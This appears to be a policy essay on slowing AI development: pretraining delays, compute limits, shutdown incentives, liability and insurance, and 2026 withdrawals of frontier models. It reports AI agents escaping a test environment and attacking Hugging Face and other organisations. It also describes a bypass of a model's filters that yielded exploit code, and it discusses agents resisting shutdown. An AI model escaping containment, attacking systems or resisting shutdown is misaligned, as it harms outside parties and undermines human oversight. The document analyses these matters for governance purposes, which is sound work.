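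Verification could still reduce capability if a government or company allowed only systems with a complete proof of safety. Developers would then have to build systems simple enough to verify, which is one of the options Yao lists. The loss of capability could be very large, because verification tools work on networks far smaller than the leading language models, and only on properties that someone can state exactly. Nobody can yet state a property such as "never helps anyone build a weapon" that precisely. Developers currently rely on testing instead, and release filters with measured error rates but no proof that they always work.

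## Pauses, delays and limits on computing power

A company can also make AI development safer by waiting. A pause leaves existing models as capable as before, and people can keep using them, but the next model arrives later.

### What companies postponed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after their models attacked outside systems. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI still had its largest reinforcement-learning run on hold in late August while it studied misalignment. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios,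 2026), Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
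- It has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees and check its safety practices.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Smaller-scale research continues, but with fewer people. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to projects such as alignment.

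Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. If so, Anthropic would have lost very little by delaying, but outsiders cannot easily check whether this was the case.

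### How six weeks can shrink to a few days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from a simulation of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Lifland (2026) reports it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and says it is probably slightly too low.

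The effect is so small mainly because research continues during the delay. In its usual form, the project's model calculates a system's capability by multiplying all the computation used for training so far by the efficiency of the best current methods. A pretraining delay holds back the growth in computation, but the methods keep getting more efficient.

Suppose methods become ten times as efficient each year and computing grows by about 180% a year, the model's assumed rate according to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026). If all training stopped for six weeks, the company would end the delay with about 11% less accumulated computation than it would otherwise have had. At the combined rate of progress, it could make that up in 13 days, so it would be 13 days behind schedule instead of 42. A year after the delay began, the missing computation would be less than 5% of a much larger total, worth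 about 5 days of progress, or about 2.5 days if better methods had meanwhile doubled the speed of progress.

This way of counting probably understates the delay, because it treats a new method as if it improved all of a company's past training. In practice, the company has to train a model with the new method to benefit from it. If a dangerous capability needed a newly pretrained model, the delay could be much closer to six weeks. But in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that can fully automate AI research.

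Customers may still wait an extra six weeks or more for the next Claude. This estimate covers only the delay to pretraining, so moving staff to alignment could slow progress further.

The 14-day wait may matter more than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which assume a company keeps the waiting period throughout the rapid progress ahead.

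| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a compulsory wait could work. The developer would save a copy of the model during training and send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. For a fixed number of days, the developer could use that copy only for safety testing. It could keep training the model in the meantime, and researchers could keep using older models.

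Those older models keep a wait from slowing research more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Their results are close to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both used the AI Futures model.

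That model recently badly underestimated the speed of progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

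The forecast dates also depend heavily on single assumptions. ronbodkin built a related model in which AI improves only slowly at judging whether a measured gain is useful in the real world, and it predicts that AI will surpass top experts at nearly all tasks in February 2029. Letting this judgement improve as fast as in the AI Futures model moved the date to June 2027. A difference of 20 months makes an estimate of 2 to 3 days look far too precise. However, an error in the forecast dates affects the simulations with and without the delay alike, so the difference between them is probably more reliable than either date. The conclusion that a single pretraining delay sets progress back by much less than six weeks is sound if research continues at nearly full speed.

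### What happens when computing power is scarce

A shortage of chips is harder to work around, because it slows both training and research. With half as many chips, a developer needs twice as long for the same training run. It can also run fewer experiments, so it finds better methods more slowly.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines these effects to predict the growth in time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. For example, if the horizon had been doubling every six months, it would double every year instead. After two years, it would be 4 times its original length rather than 16. The result assumes that developing new methods requires computing power for experiments. It would not hold if AI systems could keep improving their own software at an accelerating rate without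 more chips.

Governments can create such a shortage deliberately. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the restrictions in each of the next three years. These measures concern trade and national security, not AI safety, but they offer some evidence about how limits on training affect developers. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing frontier models and argues that democracies have a substantial lead in it.

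The restrictions have not left Chinese developers far behind. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But this gap is poor evidence of how much a shortage of chips slows progress, because Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation (training on another model's answers). Without distillation, they might be much further behind.

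Governments could also limit how companies use their chips. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. Publication would discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety work, since competitors could copy the results. Users might get faster service or higher usage limits, because more chips would be running existing models.

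Limits on computing power weaken as methods improve. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) notes that research into better methods is much harder to monitor than chips. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, a developer with the latest methods and a tenth of the chips could match today's training run within a year.

### Why some people want to slow down

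In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He warns that as AI gets better at building the next generation of AI, progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He also describes a swarm of OpenAI agents attacking targets without being asked to. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

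He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Today's models show such behaviour, and he believes that another year or two to study it could greatly reduce the risk. His own proposals may not provide that much time, since Gould and Bostock's figure of 126 days from a 60-day wait is about a third of a year.

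Lifland wants to go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, then use the time to negotiate an international agreement. He expects making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because he doubts researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with confidence. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

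Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that safety research takes time. If each generation of AI arrives before researchers know how to make it safe, even a well-funded safety programme can fail. AI systems may do much of that research, but they will need time too. He therefore wants governments and companies to prepare ways of slowing AI development before they know whether they will have to. He also thinks a slowdown could do more harm than good, for example by concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

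### If rivals continue

The most common objection is that a careful developer will fall behind a reckless one. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Carlsmith accepts that a company or country with a lead can slow down only as long as the lead lasts.

The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods, so a halt would slow China as well. The project also argues that rushing can waste a lead, because Chinese developers could steal a powerful new model soon after it is finished if American companies cannot protect its weights. Amodei said one of the main reasons for the six-week delay was to protect the weights better.

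A rival's decision may also depend on what it expects others to do. In Carlsmith's example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. You have a reason to race if the other country is racing, but if it is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which may outweigh any advantage from winning. This is more hopeful than a race in which each side always gains by going faster, but both countries have to believe the danger is real. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that rival states are unlikely to join any scheme that makes them share data and give up competitive advantages, even if inspectors could verify compliance.

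### Catching up after a pause

Another objection is that progress would rebound once a pause ended. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this would happen after a limit on training computation only if someone suddenly lifted or evaded the limit and developers could return to roughly where they would have been. Both conditions are likely for a short delay with a fixed end, such as Anthropic's. They are less likely if a government relaxes a limit gradually, or if the limit also holds back research into better methods.

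Larsen and colleagues discuss the problem in response to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He proposed that companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text, so this would cap the quality of pretraining. Companies could still discover better methods and save them for later. If the limit ended or one company broke it, capabilities could rise quickly towards their original trend. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think a later burst of progress would make the limit harmful only if it outweighed the benefit of the extra time.

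The value of the extra time depends on when it comes. Suppose a limit holds for a year and developers then make up all the lost progress in six months. Researchers get an extra year to study today's models, but they then have to deal with 18 months of new capabilities in six months. The AI Futures Project would rather see AI development slow down later, when capabilities are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

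Slower development also postpones benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. A delay of 2 to 3 days would lead to far fewer, but it would also give safety researchers almost no extra time. Carlsmith accepts that delay does this harm, but thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would still slow down considerably.

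wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, fears the opposite of a rebound. AI has advanced quickly because investors keep spending more, and a pause could frighten them away for years. This is a more serious worry for a long halt than for a six-week delay, and it depends on how companies earn money in the meantime. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, they could keep selling access to their existing models.

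## How the prospect of shutdown changes a developer's incentives

A shutdown can take away a model that people already rely on, unlike a pause, which delays a model that nobody is using yet. A developer who expects to lose a system after its first serious harm has less to gain from building it. Whether this is enough to stop the project depends on how likely the shutdown is, how long it would last, and whether the developer can avoid it.

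### Three kinds of shutdown, and who can order them

In a temporary withdrawal, a company stops offering a model but keeps its weights, so it can restore the same model later. If the company deletes the weights, it would have to pay to train the model again, though it would still know how. Only closing the programme directly stops the company from developing more capable systems, because it also ends work on later models.

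| Shutdown | What the developer keeps | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary withdrawal | Weights, methods and staff | The company; a court; some government agencies |
| Deletion of the model | Methods, staff and perhaps the data | The company; a court; a regulator, as part of a settlement |
| Closure of the programme | Little beyond what its staff remember | The company's board or owners; probably a legislature |

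European Union law gives regulators powers to withdraw AI models and systems from the market. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and make any promised safety measures binding instead. Under another article of the Act, a provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can also take high-risk AI systems off the market, even for persistent paperwork failures, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*.

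In June 2026, the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although it had no law written for this purpose. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

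The order's legal basis is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code, so the company may not have exported anything. The Commerce Department also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but its order covered foreigners from every country.

American policy has remained unclear since then. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that a June executive order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The order called instead for a voluntary framework, which the government had still not published in October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

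In July, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Congress had not passed the bill by August.

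### The dispute over California's SB 1047

People were already arguing in 2024 about whether a shutdown requirement would discourage development. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and a written description of when it would do so. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of any copies or modified versions that the developer controlled, but not deleting the weights.

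Under the bill, the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an order, damages and a penalty, but no agency could have shut down a model on its own authority. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been at most 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $100 million on that computing would have risked a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

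Critics thought the bill would do the most damage to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer might have to switch it off. Others objected that a developer could not control what strangers did with its weights and so would stop publishing them.

The bill's final wording answers Li's objection in part. The developer's shutdown duty covered only copies under its own control. People who spent less than $10 million on computing to modify a model were not developers under the bill and had none of a developer's duties. However, operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, so someone running an open model on such a cluster could have lost access that way.

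The objection about publishing weights is stronger. A developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model did not cause catastrophic harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after the first warning sign. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a company loses that control once it publishes the weights. A cautious company would therefore have had a reason to keep its most capable models closed, even if it kept building them. The bill limited this effect by excluding harm from information already publicly accessible and harm to which the model had not materially contributed.

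Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could hold back innovation, and that its focus on the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Since it never took effect, nobody knows how much development it would have discouraged.

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a developer earns V if a system stays in use and pays C to build it. With probability p, the authorities permanently shut the system down before it earns anything, and the developer loses a further L in fines, damages and lost trust. On average, the developer gains:

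(1 − p)V − pL − C

A developer builds the system if its expected return, (1 − p)V − pL − C, is positive. Here p is the chance of shutdown, V is the system's value if it is not shut down, L is the added loss if it is, and C is the cost of building it. Suppose V = 10, C = 3 and L = 2, which are illustrative numbers and not estimates for any real company. Building is then unprofitable only when p is above (V − C)/(V + L), or 7/12, which is about 58%. With a 30% chance of shutdown, the developer still expects a return of 3.4.

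The developer can also try to reduce the risk of shutdown. If spending 1 on safety cuts the probability of shutdown from 30% to 10%, the expected return rises to 9 − 0.2 − 4 = 4.8. Without any threat of shutdown, the same spending would lower the return from 7 to 6. The threat here makes spending on safety profitable, and the project is still worth doing.

The threat of shutdown can still lead a developer to choose a less capable system. Suppose a modest alternative earns 6, costs 2 to build and has a 5% chance of being shut down, with the same L. Its expected return is 4 without the threat and 3.6 under it. The capable system returns 7 without the threat, but only 3.4 under it if the developer does nothing in response. If the developer spends 1 on safety, the capable system is the better choice again. So the threat is most likely to hold back capability when more capable systems are more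 dangerous and nobody knows an affordable way to make them safer.

### When the threat no longer makes safety pay

This developer loses V + L = 12 if it is shut down, so each percentage point reduction in the probability of shutdown is worth 0.12 to it. Spending 1 on safety is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers that probability by more than about 8 percentage points. The table shows how other circumstances change the result.

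| Situation | Return without safety spending | Return after spending 1 on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent shutdown, as above | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Three-week suspension | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Safety work causes a delay, and a rival takes 20% of V | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Vague trigger, so safety cuts p only to 25% | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The three-week suspension costs only 0.6 because the calculation assumes that the system earns its 10 evenly over 50 weeks and that customers come back. The safety spending would be worthwhile only if a suspension cost at least 5, or half of everything the system could earn.

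A suspension can still change a company's behaviour if the company must fix something before returning. In the example, each week offline costs 0.2, so the developer would rather spend 1 on safeguards than stay offline for more than five extra weeks. Anthropic's suspension ended similarly. Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the government lifted its controls after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody also argues that the government found the restriction hard to sustain because comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

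Rivals affect the decision in two opposing ways. If customers would switch permanently to a rival during a shutdown, the developer has more to lose and more reason to avoid one. But if safety work delays the release, the rival may win those customers first. In the example, a delay that costs the developer more than about 16% of V cancels the benefit of the safety spending. Applying the same rule to every company would reduce this problem, because the rival would have to do the safety work too. The June order applied to one company, and Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability.

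Vague criteria for shutdown weaken the incentive because a developer can't tell what would keep its system in use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June order because the government had set no threshold for what made a model too dangerous. The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House adviser David Sacks said that a way around Fable's filters could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A developer watching this dispute might reasonably conclude that staying on good terms with the government would protect it more than improving its filters.

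A precise trigger would avoid that problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply after a loss of control, or after at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But a developer would then have less reason to prevent harms just short of those limits.

Developers may also respond to the threat by hiding incidents. Suppose a developer could spend 0.5 to conceal enough evidence to cut the probability of shutdown from 30% to 10%, without making the system any safer. Its expected return would be 5.3, higher than the 4.8 from safety work. With a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 5 to remove this advantage. SB 1047 tried to make concealment harder by requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, hire outside auditors every year and let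 employees report problems without retaliation. A government that threatens shutdown without such rules may learn less about incidents than one that makes no threat.

### When the developer cannot pay for the harm

A developer can lose only what it owns. Suppose an accident would cause 100 in damage, has a 10% chance of happening and always leads to a shutdown. If the developer has only 2 to lose, its expected return is 9 − 0.2 − 3 = 5.8, so it builds the system. The expected damage to everyone else is 10, of which the developer would pay only 0.2 on average. Threatening to sue for the full 100 would make no difference, because the developer would be bankrupt after paying 2.

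Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes dealing with this as the United States does for nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, even if the developers had not been careless. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. The law would cap developers' liability and require them to insure against it.

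Insurance replaces a possible bankruptcy with a premium the developer pays in advance. A fair premium for a 10% chance of losing 100 is 10, which lowers the expected return to 9 − 3 − 10 = −4, so the developer would not go ahead with the project. If the developer could spend 2 to reduce the chance to 1%, the premium would fall to 1. The expected return would then be 9.9 − 3 − 2 − 1 = 3.9, so the developer would build the safer version.

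Trout adds that the companies most eager to build may be those that most underestimate the danger. An insurer with its own money at risk would charge them for that danger even if they didn't believe in it. The cap keeps premiums affordable and reflects the large benefits that advanced AI could also bring. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would just make them do less.

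Experience in the nuclear industry suggests that insurers can help monitor safety. A single American pool covers the industry's liability to outsiders and sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. The industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by showing ignored warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator.

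The comparison is limited because a reactor changes slowly, while an AI developer may release several models a year, so an inspection could be out of date within months. Insurers would also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so Trout expects them to study the possible causes of an accident instead. If they set premiums too high, they could stop worthwhile projects. Trout does not claim that insurance could replace regulation, and acknowledges that liability makes it harder for new companies to enter the market and that scholars are unsure how much it would slow innovation.

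*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding care with reduced liability. Developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government oversees. Developers that met a high standard would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their customers' misuse. In the simple model, this lowers L for careful developers and should discourage fewer projects than a new penalty would. But a company with almost nothing to lose in a lawsuit has little reason to join.

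### How a weak standard can make products less safe

Most AI products involve more than one company. A general developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it for medicine, law or some other field. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can leave the product less safe than no standard.

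In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number, and the product's revenue equals its final safety level. The general developer first raises safety from zero to some level. The specialist can then raise it further but not lower it. Each company pays the square of the amount it adds, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive. In this example, the two companies split the revenue equally.

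| Minimum standard | Safety after the general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety. Once the specialist must reach 0.49, the general developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all of it. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it accepts. In this example safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, but the formulas imply that a weaker standard of 0.38 would lower it to 0.38, because the general developer would still earn slightly more by adding nothing.

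Each company would gain if both invested more in safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. A legal minimum for both solves this problem, making the product twice as safe and both companies richer. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak standard applied only to the specialist will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The proof assumes that customers pay more for safer products, that costs rise with the square of the improvement, and that companies either meet the standard or leave the market. It also assumes that there are no accidents, hidden violations or shutdowns. If customers did not pay for safety, neither company would invest in it without a standard, so adding one could hardly make matters worse.

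They also study a version in which the companies invest in both performance and safety. If improving one does not affect the cost of improving the other, a suitable standard for both companies can raise safety without lowering performance. If improving both together costs more than improving each separately, companies invest less in performance as that extra cost rises. The effect of a safety rule on capability therefore depends partly on whether making a model safer makes its performance more expensive to improve, which the experiments on filtering and refusal training try to determine.

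A threat of shutdown could backfire in a similar way if it applied only to specialists. A hospital software company might lose its product after an accident while the developer of the underlying model kept selling to everyone else. The developer would then have less reason to make the model safe, and the software company might be unable to fix it.

### Is a system that accepts being switched off less capable?

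A shutdown order can also fail if the system itself resists. A capable agent with a goal might do so because it cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off. Developers can try to build agents that accept shutdown, but this might reduce what the agents can do while running.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, examines a robot's incentive to accept shutdown. The robot is considering an action but does not know whether a person would want it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

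- If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it waits, and the person always chooses correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not. The average result is 6.

A robot that wants what the person wants therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, because it is uncertain whether its action is good. If it were sure the action was good, it would expect to gain nothing by waiting. The value of waiting also depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better by acting at once when the person is wrong more than 40% of the time.

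In this game, accepting the off switch makes the robot more useful, at least when the person's judgement is good. But waiting carries no penalty in the game. An agent that stopped for approval at each of 500 steps would be very slow, even if it was just as skilled. An agent can accept shutdown without asking permission, though, by working until someone interrupts it.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested a different approach in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids. Each agent shut down after a fixed number of moves unless it pressed a button that gave it more time. An ordinary agent learns to press the button whenever this lets it collect more coins.

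The researchers changed the reward by dividing the value of the coins an agent collected by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so a perfect short run earned as much as a perfect long one. They also reduced the reward each time the agent repeated a length it had already chosen. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs almost at random and to collect coins well in both, nearly as well as ordinary agents given the same amount of training.

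The researchers argue that an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one would not give up anything to prevent its shutdown, even if it presses the delay button about half the time. In follow-up experiments with neural networks, agents trained to have no such preference scored over 10% higher than ordinary agents on the same measure of usefulness when tested on grids they had not seen before.

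That is encouraging evidence that accepting shutdown doesn't have to make an agent less capable, but collecting coins on a small grid is much easier than the work people now give AI agents. Each run is also scored for usefulness against what was possible in a run of that length, so an agent's score doesn't drop if it chooses a short run when a long one would have collected more coins. A user who wants an agent to finish a week-long programming project cares how long it runs. If the agent is indifferent to stopping early, it may do less to protect the project from a crash or an expired password, and nobody has measured how much that would matter.

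## What happened after products caused harm or were withdrawn

How much the threat of a shutdown deters developers depends partly on how governments, courts and customers responded to earlier failures. AI companies have had only a few failures of this kind, most of them in 2026. The record is longer for driverless cars, where one company gave up its taxi service after an injury while its main rival kept growing. It is longest for medical devices, where economists have measured how lawsuits and accidents affected later inventions.

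### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw both three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's filters and prompted it to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

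Anthropic wrote on 12 June that nobody had told it of a bypass that led to a harmful result. The government therefore acted on a fear of harm, so its order is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real accident. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the administration also thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns.

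The models came back in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to:

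- give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them and their safeguards before release;
- tell the government quickly about serious ways around its filters;
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research.

None of these terms limits how capable Anthropic's next model may be. The new filter reduces what users get, and government testing could delay later releases. Anthropic also remained exposed to another order, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reserved the right in his June letter to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

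Anthropic kept releasing stronger models after the 19-day withdrawal, with Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, though nobody can say what it would have released without the order. The withdrawal does not seem to have deterred its investors either. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggested that the risk of another forced withdrawal could interfere with the company's plan to sell shares to the public. But by late October, Anthropic was presenting one of the largest share offerings in history to investors, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

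Users probably lost more, at least for a few days. The best evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 because of action by the country's data-protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe, using a sample of over 8,000. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools that get around internet blocks. Fable's users were less affected because Anthropic's other models stayed available.

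Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It suspects that no developer can yet build a filter that nobody can bypass. If so, a rule against any bypass would stop every release. The government never applied such a rule to the whole industry, but OpenAI also came under pressure. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners.

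### Models that broke into real systems

AI models did cause real harm a few weeks later, in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents attacking for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

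The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were looking for a hidden piece of text in what their instructions called a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside computers within about an hour. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

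The main consequences by the end of November were these:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic | Stopped all its cybersecurity tests |
| By August | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks |
| 29 September | A legal nonprofit | Sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law |
| 9 October | The White House | Told all AI companies to report incidents at once |
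| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission | Demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| November | Four nonprofits | Sued five developers, seeking a court order |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI, seeking a court order and penalties |

The companies' own pauses came first and had the most direct effect on development. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had resumed its cybersecurity tests and most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, though some high-risk training tasks were still awaiting review. The company has also agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation, according to Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents.

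The lawsuits could matter more in the long run. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the first, in which Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relies on a Californian law in force since January. That law bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Courts have yet to settle how liability works for autonomous systems, and *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes this as an open legal question.

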